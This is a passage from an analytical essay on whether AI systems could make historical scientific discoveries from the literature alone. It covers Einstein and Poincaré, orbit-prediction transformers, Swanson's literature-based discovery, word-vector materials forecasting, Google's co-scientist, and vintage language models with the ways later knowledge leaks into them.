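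The examples of Lorentz and Poincaré make it hard to call the discovery "necessary". Lorentz blamed his failure on clinging to the idea that only t was the true time. Poincaré, one of the ablest mathematicians alive, had the principle of relativity, the equations and the clock procedure, and his version makes the same predictions as Einstein's for electricity and light in moving bodies. Yet according to Darrigol, he never discussed the slowing of moving clocks, and he ignored Einstein's point of view for the rest of his life. Poincaré is about the closest historical example of a searcher with the same literature as Einstein, and he did not arrive at Einstein's theory of space and time.

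The answer depends on which discovery we mean. The equations of special relativity were nearly a multiple discovery, and somebody would very probably have completed them without Einstein, but nobody else is on record as having discovered the new account of time. If we tested a model by asking for the equations, Lorentz and Poincaré would also do well on the test, but they would both fail if it asked for the interpretation.

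There is less evidence that someone else would have discovered general relativity. In November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert derived its central equations at almost the same time as Einstein, by a more elegant method. But the two men were writing to each other frequently, and Einstein had already published much of the framework, including the idea that gravity needs a curved geometry. Hilbert's work is therefore good evidence that the last stage was within reach of anyone who had Einstein's premises, which Zahavy already grants. But it doesn't show whether someone else would have thought of the equivalence principle. Einstein published that idea early, after which nobody could discover it independently, so we can't tell whether someone else would soon have found it or whether it would have taken decades without him.

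### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Some people expect that a large enough model trained to predict data will have to find the laws behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They wanted to know whether a model could get from Kepler's description of the shape of planetary orbits to Newton's explanation of them with a force.

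They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to predict each planet's next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means an exact match.

Then they trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had picked up the law while learning to predict orbits should need only a few examples. But the model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the model's answers on each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, all nonsensical. One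 depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. As a check, they had a simple method predict the forces from the true masses, positions and velocities. The same formula search, applied to those predictions, recovered Newton's law on all five samples.

The group also ran a small test on three language models whose training text certainly covered Newton: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models were given 450 positions and the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of their answers were poor. The test was small and these models are now well behind the best, but it does show that a model can have a law in its training text and still not recognise when it applies.

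In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after 20 billion symbols of training, its map of space was too rough to give the accurate distances needed to compute the force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given 100 past positions, their model internally represented the shape of each ellipse almost exactly, which matches Kepler's description of orbits. When limited to the last two positions, it represented the Newtonian force instead, with an R² of about 0.999.

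This shows that transformers can represent Newton's law, but it doesn't amount to a machine discovering it. The researchers chose two positions because they knew that, over short intervals, Newton's equation needs only the present position and the one before. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the model, which never produced an equation. The Kepler version also predicted orbits better, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept it instead of the version that represented Newton's law.

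Neither experiment directly tests whether an AI with the same literature would make the same discovery, because the orbital models had no literature. Newton had Galileo's work on falling bodies, the concept of force and a great deal of mathematics as well as the orbits. The experiments do show that a model's success at predicting a field's data is not good evidence that it has learned the field's laws or would find the next one.

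### Who chooses the question?

In *The Einstein AI model*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf instead thinks language models fall short because they are good at answering questions but bad at doubting what they have learned. He was a straight-A student who found, when he started his PhD, that the same weakness made him a mediocre researcher. In his view, models fill in gaps between things people already know, whereas a breakthrough comes from asking "What if everyone is wrong about this?" He considers even AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished Go experts in 2016, an excellent solution to a problem that the rules of Go already defined, and thinks the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go itself.

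Wolf's further claim that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts is out of date. Shalyt and colleagues point out that the OpenAI model that disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 2026 combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. But Erdős had posed the problem in 1946, so this example doesn't contradict Wolf's main point.

His CRISPR example supports him less well. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed turning CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, into a tool for editing genes, and he cites this as the sort of leap that obedient students don't make. But in the same year, 2012, Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Lithuania independently showed that the system's cutting protein could be programmed to cut chosen stretches of DNA, so a new question can also be ripe, with more than one group ready to ask it.

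The origin of general relativity also makes choosing a question look less mysterious. In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark commissioned Einstein to write a review of relativity. As Zahavy recounts, Einstein went through the established branches of physics to see whether each fitted the new theory. Electromagnetism already did, and mechanics needed some changes. While finishing the review, he felt he had to extend the theory to accelerated motion, and had what he called his happiest thought. An AI agent could do this kind of systematic check if asked, but it is less clear that it would then consider the gap it found worth eight years of work.

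Shalyt and colleagues think models lack this kind of judgement. They write that novelty is easy to find in a large enough search. The hard part is estimating how much an idea will yield for the effort, including whether it can be carried out and tested. Leading physicists have a "gut feeling" for this, but they rarely write it down as a procedure, so models have little to learn it from. The literature shows which questions proved fruitful, but it is a much worse guide to the ones people tried for a year and dropped, since few journals publish those.

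Persistence is a related problem. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, which tends to favour the consensus of a field. As Wolf told Fortune (2025), models predict the most likely thing, while discovery usually calls for the most interesting one. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller went against expectations for years before they found a new family of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. A model that returns to the accepted view whenever its idea looks odd would have a low q for discoveries that overturn that view. In 1904 the accepted view included the ether, and almost all the available literature on light assumed it. Training and prompting can change this tendency. Someone can tell a model to assume that the ether doesn't exist and work out what follows, but whoever thinks to give that instruction has already done part of Einstein's work.

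### Telling the right candidate from the wrong ones

The more tries a searcher needs, the more accurately it has to tell right candidates from wrong ones. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of right candidates and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 3,000 candidates, the reviewer will accept about three right ones and thirty wrong ones, which is a manageable number. If only one in a million is right, the reviewer has to go through three million candidates to accept about three right ones, and will also accept about 30,000 wrong ones. An AI with low odds can make up for them with more tries only if checking is very accurate and takes little effort.

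Mathematics is the most favourable case, because a computer can check a formal proof almost without error. Checking a result in laboratory science may take months, and in fundamental physics it may need an instrument that nobody has built.

Even Einstein made a mistake at the selection stage. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had an expression for the curvature of spacetime that was very close to the correct one. They rejected it because they wrongly believed that it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The error came from an assumption about what weak gravity looks like, and Einstein took two years to find it. Zahavy describes selection as a search and thinks that current systems could, in principle, avoid such a mistake by testing which assumptions to drop. If so, a machine might have done better than Einstein at this part of the work.

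The shift in Mercury's orbit was far too small a clue to suggest curved spacetime to anyone, and in 1907 astronomers thought they could explain it with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. But in November 1915 Einstein used the shift to test his new equations, and they gave the right figure. Data can be too scarce to suggest a theory and still be enough to choose between candidates. Zahavy's point about scarce data is a strong argument against finding general relativity by induction, but a much weaker one against finding it by search. The Mercury figure had been in the published literature for decades, so any searcher with a candidate theory could have tested it against that figure.

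## Can coming discoveries be predicted from the published literature alone?

If all the ingredients of a discovery are in print, somebody might be able to make the discovery just by reading. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson argued that journals contain many discoveries of this kind, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Specialists seldom read outside their own field, so two facts that together answer a question can go unconnected for years when they appear in journals with no readers in common.

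### Swanson's missing links

Swanson looked for three things, A, B and C, such that some papers link A to B, others link B to C, and none links A to C. His first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off much of the blood supply to the fingers and toes. The method goes like this:

1. Start from a problem, C, which here is Raynaud's syndrome.
2. Find out from the papers on C what goes wrong in the body, B. In Raynaud's it is the circulation of the blood.
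3. Search the rest of the literature for anything, A, that affects B. Papers on fish oil reported that it improves circulation.
4. Check that nobody has already connected A with C.
5. Propose the missing link, that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's, for doctors to test.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) then compared fish oil with an olive-oil placebo in 32 patients. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on the history of the method, clinical studies supported this hypothesis and two later ones: that magnesium might relieve migraines, and that endurance athletes might have a higher risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

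We can't tell from three successes how often the method works, and it produces a huge number of candidates. Suppose there are 10,000 medical topics and each has published links to 100 others, chosen at random. From any one topic, two steps along these links reach about 63% of the others (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Nearly all of those thousands of unpublished links will be worthless, so most of the work is in choosing which to take seriously.

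Swanson supplied the recognised problems himself rather than finding them in the literature. He had Raynaud's syndrome and frequent migraines, and he was a lifelong runner with atrial fibrillation. This doesn't make his hypotheses less correct, and having Raynaud's gave him no information about fish oil. Arrowsmith, the program he later built with Neil Smalheiser, requires even more input from the user, who enters both A and C while the program only looks for the Bs that connect them. Later researchers tested their own programs on the fish-oil case, but they already knew the answer when they decided which links to follow.

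### Word vectors and thermoelectric materials

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, replaced Swanson's reading with statistics. They collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and kept the 1.5 million that were relevant to inorganic materials. They then ran Word2vec, a program that gives each word a vector (here a list of 200 numbers) and adjusts it until it can be used to predict the words that appear nearby. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, the five materials closest to lithium cobalt oxide, which is used in the positive electrodes of batteries, were all other battery electrode materials, although no chemical knowledge had been explicitly programmed in.

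The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chemical formulas and ordinary words have vectors of the same kind, so the researchers could rank every material by its closeness to the word "thermoelectric". A thermoelectric material turns heat into electricity. Some materials ranked highly although no abstract had ever mentioned them alongside that word, and the researchers treated these as predictions.

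This is Swanson's method with thousands of Bs at once. One of the top predictions, a compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium, scored well because its formula tends to appear near words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which also appear near the names of known thermoelectrics. The essay on Swanson explains the mathematics. Word2vec approximately compresses a table that records, for each pair of words x and y,

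log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

or how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. With 500,000 words, the table has 250 billion cells. A few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce all of them exactly, so the program fills in each cell partly from the pattern of similar words. A pair that has never occurred together can therefore get a high score.

To test the predictions, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained separate vectors on the abstracts available at 18 dates from 2001 to 2018, took the top 50 untried materials each time, and checked which ones later appeared in the literature as thermoelectrics. On average, a material in the top 50 was eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years as a random unstudied material. It was three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, a property that most thermoelectrics need. The second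 comparison is fairer, since any materials scientist would start by looking for a band gap.

| Top five predictions from abstracts before 2009 | What happened by 2019 |
|---|---|
| CuGaTe₂ | Reported in 2012, and one of the best thermoelectrics known in 2019 |
| ReS₂ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric after 8–9 years |
| CdIn₂Te₄ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric after 8–9 years |
| HgZnTe | Not studied; contains toxic mercury |
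| SmInO₃ | Not studied; contains expensive elements |

An unplanned check gave similar evidence. The team searched the literature by hand for its first 150 predictions, which it had made from the full set of abstracts. Other researchers had already studied 48 of them as thermoelectrics, in papers outside the collection.

The method only works for things that already have a name. Tshitoyan and colleagues repeated the test with "topological insulator", a material that conducts electricity only on its surface, but they couldn't start before 2011 because until then the phrase was too rare to get a vector. Researchers could have used Word2vec to find more topological insulators once physicists had the idea, but not to come up with the idea itself. The essay on Swanson now looks too pessimistic in suggesting that large language models are likely to share the limits of all methods based on which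 words occur together. An OpenAI model has disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and the disproof took a long chain of reasoning.

### Forecasting the scientists

The eight-fold figure measures whether scientists studied a material, and they might have studied it and found it useless. A better way to see this is to split the chance that a good result appears in print into two parts:

P(reported) = P(somebody studies it) × P(it works, given that somebody studies it).

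Suppose two materials each have a 50% chance of working. Thermoelectrics researchers handle the first every week, so there is a 40% chance that one of them tests it within five years. Only pigment chemists know the second, so its chance of being tested in that time is 2%. The chance of a reported success is then 20% for the first and 1% for the second. A model that forecasts publications well will rank the first far above the second, even though they are equally likely to work.

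Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, replicated the Word2vec analysis and compared it with a model that also used papers' author lists to identify who works on what. Their model treats the literature as a network that connects researchers to the topics they write about. A path might go from "thermoelectric" to an author who has used the word, and then to a material in another of that author's papers. If many such paths lead to a material, somebody is well placed to try it. Adding information about researchers roughly doubled the precision of the forecasts, the share of predicted materials that scientists went on to report. Sourati and Evans conclude that such models work by "predicting human predictions".

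The literature seems to be a guide both to what is true and to what scientists will do next. Tshitoyan and colleagues also compared their ranking with physics calculations that had played no part in the training. Their top ten untried materials had an average computed power factor, one measure of thermoelectric performance, 3.6 times that of the other candidates. On 83 materials that experimenters had measured, the word-based ranking matched the laboratory results better than the physics calculations did, with a rank correlation of 59% against 31%. Scientists' habits alone couldn't easily explain these results. But the ranking also depended on how scientists wrote. ReS₂ jumped up the ranking in 2015, around the time that another layered material set a performance record and scientists began to write about layered materials differently.

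The result fits Merton's condition that enough investigators must have turned their attention to a problem. It also makes these forecasts less useful for predicting what machines will find. A model given data on where human researchers are working can estimate when they will reach a result, but the estimate wouldn't apply to an AI system, which may search elsewhere.

### Ideas that people are unlikely to reach

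A model that can estimate what scientists will think of can also be used to look for sound ideas that they won't think of. *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), an earlier paper on the same approach, argues that because the world already has tens of millions of scientists and engineers, a machine that thinks like them adds less than one that finds ideas they would miss.

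Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built such a system for research on language models. They took 16,068 conference papers, had a language model break each one into short statements of method, and grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". An average paper contains about three. They then trained two small models. The first scores coherence, or how plausible it is that a set of atoms would appear together in one paper. The second scores availability, by comparing the set with the past work of 39,791 authors and checking whether a group of them comes close to it. The system ranks each combination S by

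F(S) = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both scores put on a common scale. When β is 0, the system picks the combinations most like existing papers, and when β is 1 it picks the ones furthest from anybody's experience.

To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025 and ranked all 1,143,135 possible combinations of three atoms. Papers published in 2025 contained 2,424 of these combinations. With β set to 0, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424, or 35.9 times as many as expected by chance.

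Most of those combinations weren't new, which makes that number less impressive. In 733 of the 762 cases, the same three atoms had already appeared together in an earlier paper, so the system had mostly predicted that researchers would continue what they were already doing. Of the 1,411 combinations that were new in 2025, it found 29, or 2.1%. Raising β to 0.4 increased this to 40, which is 3.24 times chance but only one in 250 of the 10,000 candidates. Sharing three atoms is also a looser match than having the same idea, and in other tests, a model has to recover the idea of a hidden paper from its reference list.

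A deeper problem with this test is that the better the system is at finding ideas people won't reach, the fewer of those ideas people will publish. At β = 0.9, the top 10,000 contained none of the 2025 combinations. Those 10,000 might be brilliant ideas that nobody will have for decades, or nonsense, and we can't tell which by counting later papers. Artiles and colleagues accept that one year is too short and call their test an early proxy.

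They also had a language model turn each combination into a short proposal, and ten raters with postgraduate degrees scored ten proposals from each method. The alien proposals and those from Claude Opus 4.7 tied at 4.03, while proposals built on three atoms picked at random still got 3.75. A good language model can apparently write a respectable proposal around almost any three ideas. An automated system then ran small experiments on the same proposals and wrote up the results, and a language model judge placed the random ones clearly last. Even a little experimental work seems to separate good ideas from bad ones better than reading proposals does.

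The clearest result is that Claude often repeated itself when researchers asked it for one idea at a time. Across 300 separate requests, it gave only about 56 distinct ideas, compared with 225 for the alien system. This quantifies the concern that many runs of one model are a poor substitute for many researchers. Part of the repetition comes from how people ask, since the count rose to 198 when Claude produced all 300 ideas in one go and could see what it had already written.

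The alien system can only recombine atoms already in the literature, so it could not have produced a new concept such as Einstein's account of time. It also can't distinguish ideas researchers have overlooked from ideas they avoid as dangerous. Artiles and colleagues recommend a separate safety analysis before anyone applies the method to fields where results could be misused.

### Google's co-scientist and the missing tails

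In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini language model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and others rank them in a tournament and revise the winners. Its best-known success concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which make their own capsids but no tails. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years trying to understand how cf-PICIs could occur in so many species when a tail normally attaches to only a few.

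*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the co-scientist on a question the group had already answered in the laboratory, which was how cf-PICIs spread across species. The group had found that cf-PICI capsids leave the cell without tails and then pick up loose tails from various phages, including phages of other species. They gave the system the question and some background, but none of their unpublished results. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages.

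According to ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), the writer David Gerard objected that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team that already contained a version of the hypothesis. That paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero et al., 2023), does contain much of the hypothesis. It reports that cf-PICIs make everything they need except the tails, which they take from phages. The remaining step was to see that the tails need not come from the "helper" phage that sets the process off. The laboratory study, *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025), describes this as its hypothesis.

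This leaves the kind of gap Swanson looked for. The 2023 paper linked cf-PICIs to phage tails, and phage biologists had known for decades that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect. Anyone who combined these facts could guess that an element found in many species uses many tails.

In an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa said they had kept the new result secret because they wanted to patent it, so Costa is confident that the system never had access to it. Penadés agrees that the ingredients were public and says this made it the perfect test. His own group had the same facts for years but missed the connection because they assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell already has its tail. According to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a post on a microbial ecology blog, the background the group supplied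 was all public, and seven other AI systems given the same information didn't suggest anything about capsids and tails. This is decent evidence that the 2023 paper didn't make the answer obvious. But the co-scientist ran for days and the others for minutes, so it may have succeeded by searching longer.

The objection is therefore strong against headlines claiming that AI solved a ten-year problem in two days, but weaker against the claim that the system found something its users hadn't published. Penadés's group also spent much of those years on experiments, which the co-scientist didn't do.

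Accounts differ on how closely the two answers matched. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, write that the hypothesis "precisely matched" the main discovery. Penadés is more reserved. The system named the tails and pointed to the two proteins that join them to the capsid, but it did not explain how or when the capsids and tails meet, and its output lacked many of the new concepts in the laboratory paper. When the group asked it to explain how this could work, he says, the reply was "crap". The co-scientist reached the conclusion without the mechanism, so whether it made the same discovery depends on how strict the standard is.

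This is also only one success, with no record of how many similar questions the system would get wrong. Penadés suggested the test because Costa had already asked the co-scientist how bacteria begin to pass DNA directly to one another, which nobody knew, and the five hypotheses it returned looked good. Costa's laboratory would have needed many months to find out whether even the top hypothesis was right.

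## Can a model trained only on old texts reach later discoveries?

A modern language model has usually been trained on text about any famous discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using models of the past to study human psychology, warns that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model playing an astronomer of 1907 could avoid mentioning Einstein and still be less likely to propose the planet Vulcan, because its training data includes Einstein's later explanation of Mercury's orbit. A vintage model avoids this problem because its developers train it from scratch on text from before a chosen date.

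### Two versions of the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the simpler version at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI Achieve 'Einstein-Style' Scientific Breakthroughs?"), a Chinese newspaper article (张, 2026), reports that Hassabis sees this as a test of artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

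A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier in one respect. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a complete library from 1911 would contain the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model couldn't produce. The model would still have to realise that gravity needs a curved geometry and then find the equations, which took Einstein another four years. But a test of Zahavy's claim would need a cutoff of 1906. The need for this earlier cutoff is easy to overlook in hindsight. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which describes Hassabis's proposal, lists the equivalence principle among Einstein's starting points, alongside Maxwell's theory and the shift in Mercury's orbit.

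Five researchers published a more detailed version of the test in May 2026. It goes like this:

1. The developers give a testing team the AI system's design and training methods.
2. An expert committee chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles all the knowledge available before it, leaving out everything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
3. The testers direct the system to the problems that scientists of the time faced, without drawing attention to facts that only hindsight shows to be important.
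4. The system can ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the results of any experiment that scientists of the period had done or could have done.
5. The test ends when the system announces an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

This version supplies a recognised problem and new data, two ingredients that old texts alone may lack. The third step is the hardest to carry out fairly. For special relativity, one proposed task is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, when the new theory predicted it, so the question would give away part of the answer. The pass mark is also debatable, because Poincaré might have met it without giving up the ether.

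### What the vintage models have produced

The three vintage models in the table are small by current standards. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave each model 1,172 of the harder questions from a multiple-choice test of school science. The last column shows the percentage each model got right. Most questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25%.

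| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | School science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, or Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 4 billion | Modern text | 2025 | 51.6% |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 and used it to make the most direct attempt at the Einstein test. He hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. After pretraining, he trained the model on extra physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, lists the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot objects and radioactive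 decay. For general relativity, he also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift.

In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but doesn't make them any faster, which is very hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light arrives in packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency f. The fastest electrons then leave with energy

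K = hf − W,

where h is a constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. Brighter light contains more packets, but each packet has the same energy as before.

When Hla prompted GPT-1900 with the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. 张 calls this close to the idea of light quanta. I give it less credit because, without the link between energy and frequency, pulses don't explain why brighter light fails to produce faster electrons. The idea may not have been new either. George Stokes proposed in the 1890s that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses, and a model trained on the books of the period could have picked this up. In most other cases the model failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without correctly relating the phenomena. There is also a selection problem. We notice the answer about pulses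 because we already know about photons, but a physicist reading the same outputs in 1900 would have had little reason to pick it out.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a larger model they trained on English-language books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such a model can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, Turing's imaginary computing machine of 1936, or the photocopying process Chester Carlson patented in 1942.

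Levine and colleagues report results on a more modest task, writing short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They gave Talkie a few example programs and 100 tries at each new problem. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, it was given a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus to a minus to make a function that shifts them back. They think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The success rate rises slowly as the models get bigger, but stays far below that of models trained on the web.

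They also planned to release a model in the summer of 2026 that would be about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter Talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

TypewriterLM has the cutoff closest to the one Hassabis proposed. Luo and colleagues tested its language skills and its knowledge of history, but they didn't ask it to make discoveries. So the main evidence on whether a vintage model can reach later discoveries is Hla's experiment, in which the model mostly failed.

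### Why these failures are weak evidence

Some of the discoveries that Hla asked for were not ripe at his cutoff. Poincaré's 1902 book and Lorentz's 1904 equations came later, and general relativity builds on special relativity. Even the photoelectric effect was only partly understood, because it was 1902 before Philipp Lenard published his measurements of how the electrons' speed depends on the light's brightness. On the ripe-ingredients view, a searcher with a library from 1899 should usually fail to find these theories, so the failures can't count against that view. Hla has also built *GPT-1905*, whose cutoff is better suited to testing special relativity. According to its description, the model was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905 and learned about Lorentz's electron theory and Planck's early work, but not about special relativity or the photon.

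The models are also very weak. The basic version of GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions. This somewhat understates its ability, since some of the questions assume later knowledge and modern wording puts old models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test about everyday situations in older prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%. But Talkie got barely a third of the school questions right, while a modern model less than a third of its size got about half. The failure of such weak models to reach later discoveries in physics is therefore little evidence that those discoveries can't be reached from old texts.

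One reason for this weakness is poor text quality. Every document from before 1931 was originally on paper, and conventional scanning programs misread old type. In Talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues trained models on scanned text and on the same texts typed out by people. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on the typed text. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Equations probably fare worse than prose, because a program can guess a misread word from its neighbours much more easily than a misread exponent.

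Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of Talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and numeracy, but worse on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap, and the researchers suspect that scanning errors and the mix of subjects explain the rest.

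The training texts also have large gaps. Talkie's are mostly in English and TypewriterLM's are all in English, but Einstein wrote his relativity papers in German and Poincaré's 1902 book was in French. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from the Harvard Library's book collections. Its one dedicated source of scientific papers, from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13%. So "everything known by 1913" overstates what the model was trained on.

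A model may also assign a high probability to a good answer without being able to write one. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. The first test compared the probability each model assigned to the right answer with the probabilities it assigned to several wrong ones. Talkie beat its web-trained twin on knowledge and inference, by 44% to 34%. But when the models had to write their own answers, the vintage models were not competitive with commercial ones. A test like Hla's requires a model to write the discovery itself, which is the skill vintage models lack most.

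Training on more old text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The models that produced new mathematics in 2026 are far more capable. The experiment Hassabis described may therefore require a way to train a much more capable model on the same text.

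### How later knowledge gets in

A success would need to be interpreted almost as carefully as a failure, because later information can leak into the training data. The simplest form of leakage is text with the wrong date. When someone asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it answered Franklin Roosevelt and named three of his laws. A reader in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York, but not the National Recovery Act. Talkie can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues had built a filter to remove documents containing anachronisms. Such information can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

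Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from misdated journal volumes. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year of its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a 1913 cutoff if the journal began before then. This is particularly worrying for the Einstein test because *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's main papers on both theories of relativity, was founded in the eighteenth century.

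To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated how surprising each model found them. The measure is

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes,

where P is the probability the model gives to the description of the event. Surprise began to rise around each vintage model's cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it stayed flat. This shows that the cutoffs mostly hold, but an average over hundreds of events can't rule out a few leaked documents about physics.

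They also asked the models directly about a subset of the events. The conversational version of Talkie correctly described and dated 34.5% of those before its cutoff and almost none after it. TypewriterLM's best version did so for 6.2% before its cutoff and about one event in a thousand after it. The low scores after the cutoff are limited evidence against leaks, because a model that recalls only 6% of the events its training texts cover would also fail to recall most events that had leaked in. As vintage models improve, leaks should therefore become easier to detect and help the models more.

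Hla's cutoffs were also less strict than the name GPT-1900 suggests. In his description of a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, he says the standard model's training text includes some material from after 1900. He built the physics reasoning versions on a model that had extra training on physics texts from before 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in December 1900, so those texts could have contained a large part of the answer about light.

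Later knowledge can also leak in through the training that turns a text predictor into a conversational model. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's replies, then trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but this process left an earlier version of Talkie writing in numbered lists like those on a modern website. That style does no harm in a physics test, but a grader trained on modern physics is a greater risk because it may reward answers that are closer to the truth, and over thousands of rewards the model could learn to favour them.

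Luo and colleagues found a partial solution. They built TypewriterLM's example answers out of passages from old texts, allowing only words from the passage and a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped select examples, but they didn't supply the content of the answers. The loss in quality was fairly small. In a comparison on 376 prompts, a judge preferred TypewriterLM's reply to GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time, although GPT-1900 had learned from replies that a modern model wrote freely.

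Even a model whose training data contains no later texts can get hints from the prompt. In 1900, physicists had dozens of unexplained results, most of which turned out not to need a new theory. Someone who shows a model only the photoelectric effect and the radiation from hot objects has already picked out the two that led to quantum theory. The lift thought experiment is a bigger hint, because recognizing its importance was most of the work of finding the equivalence principle.

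### What a decisive test would need

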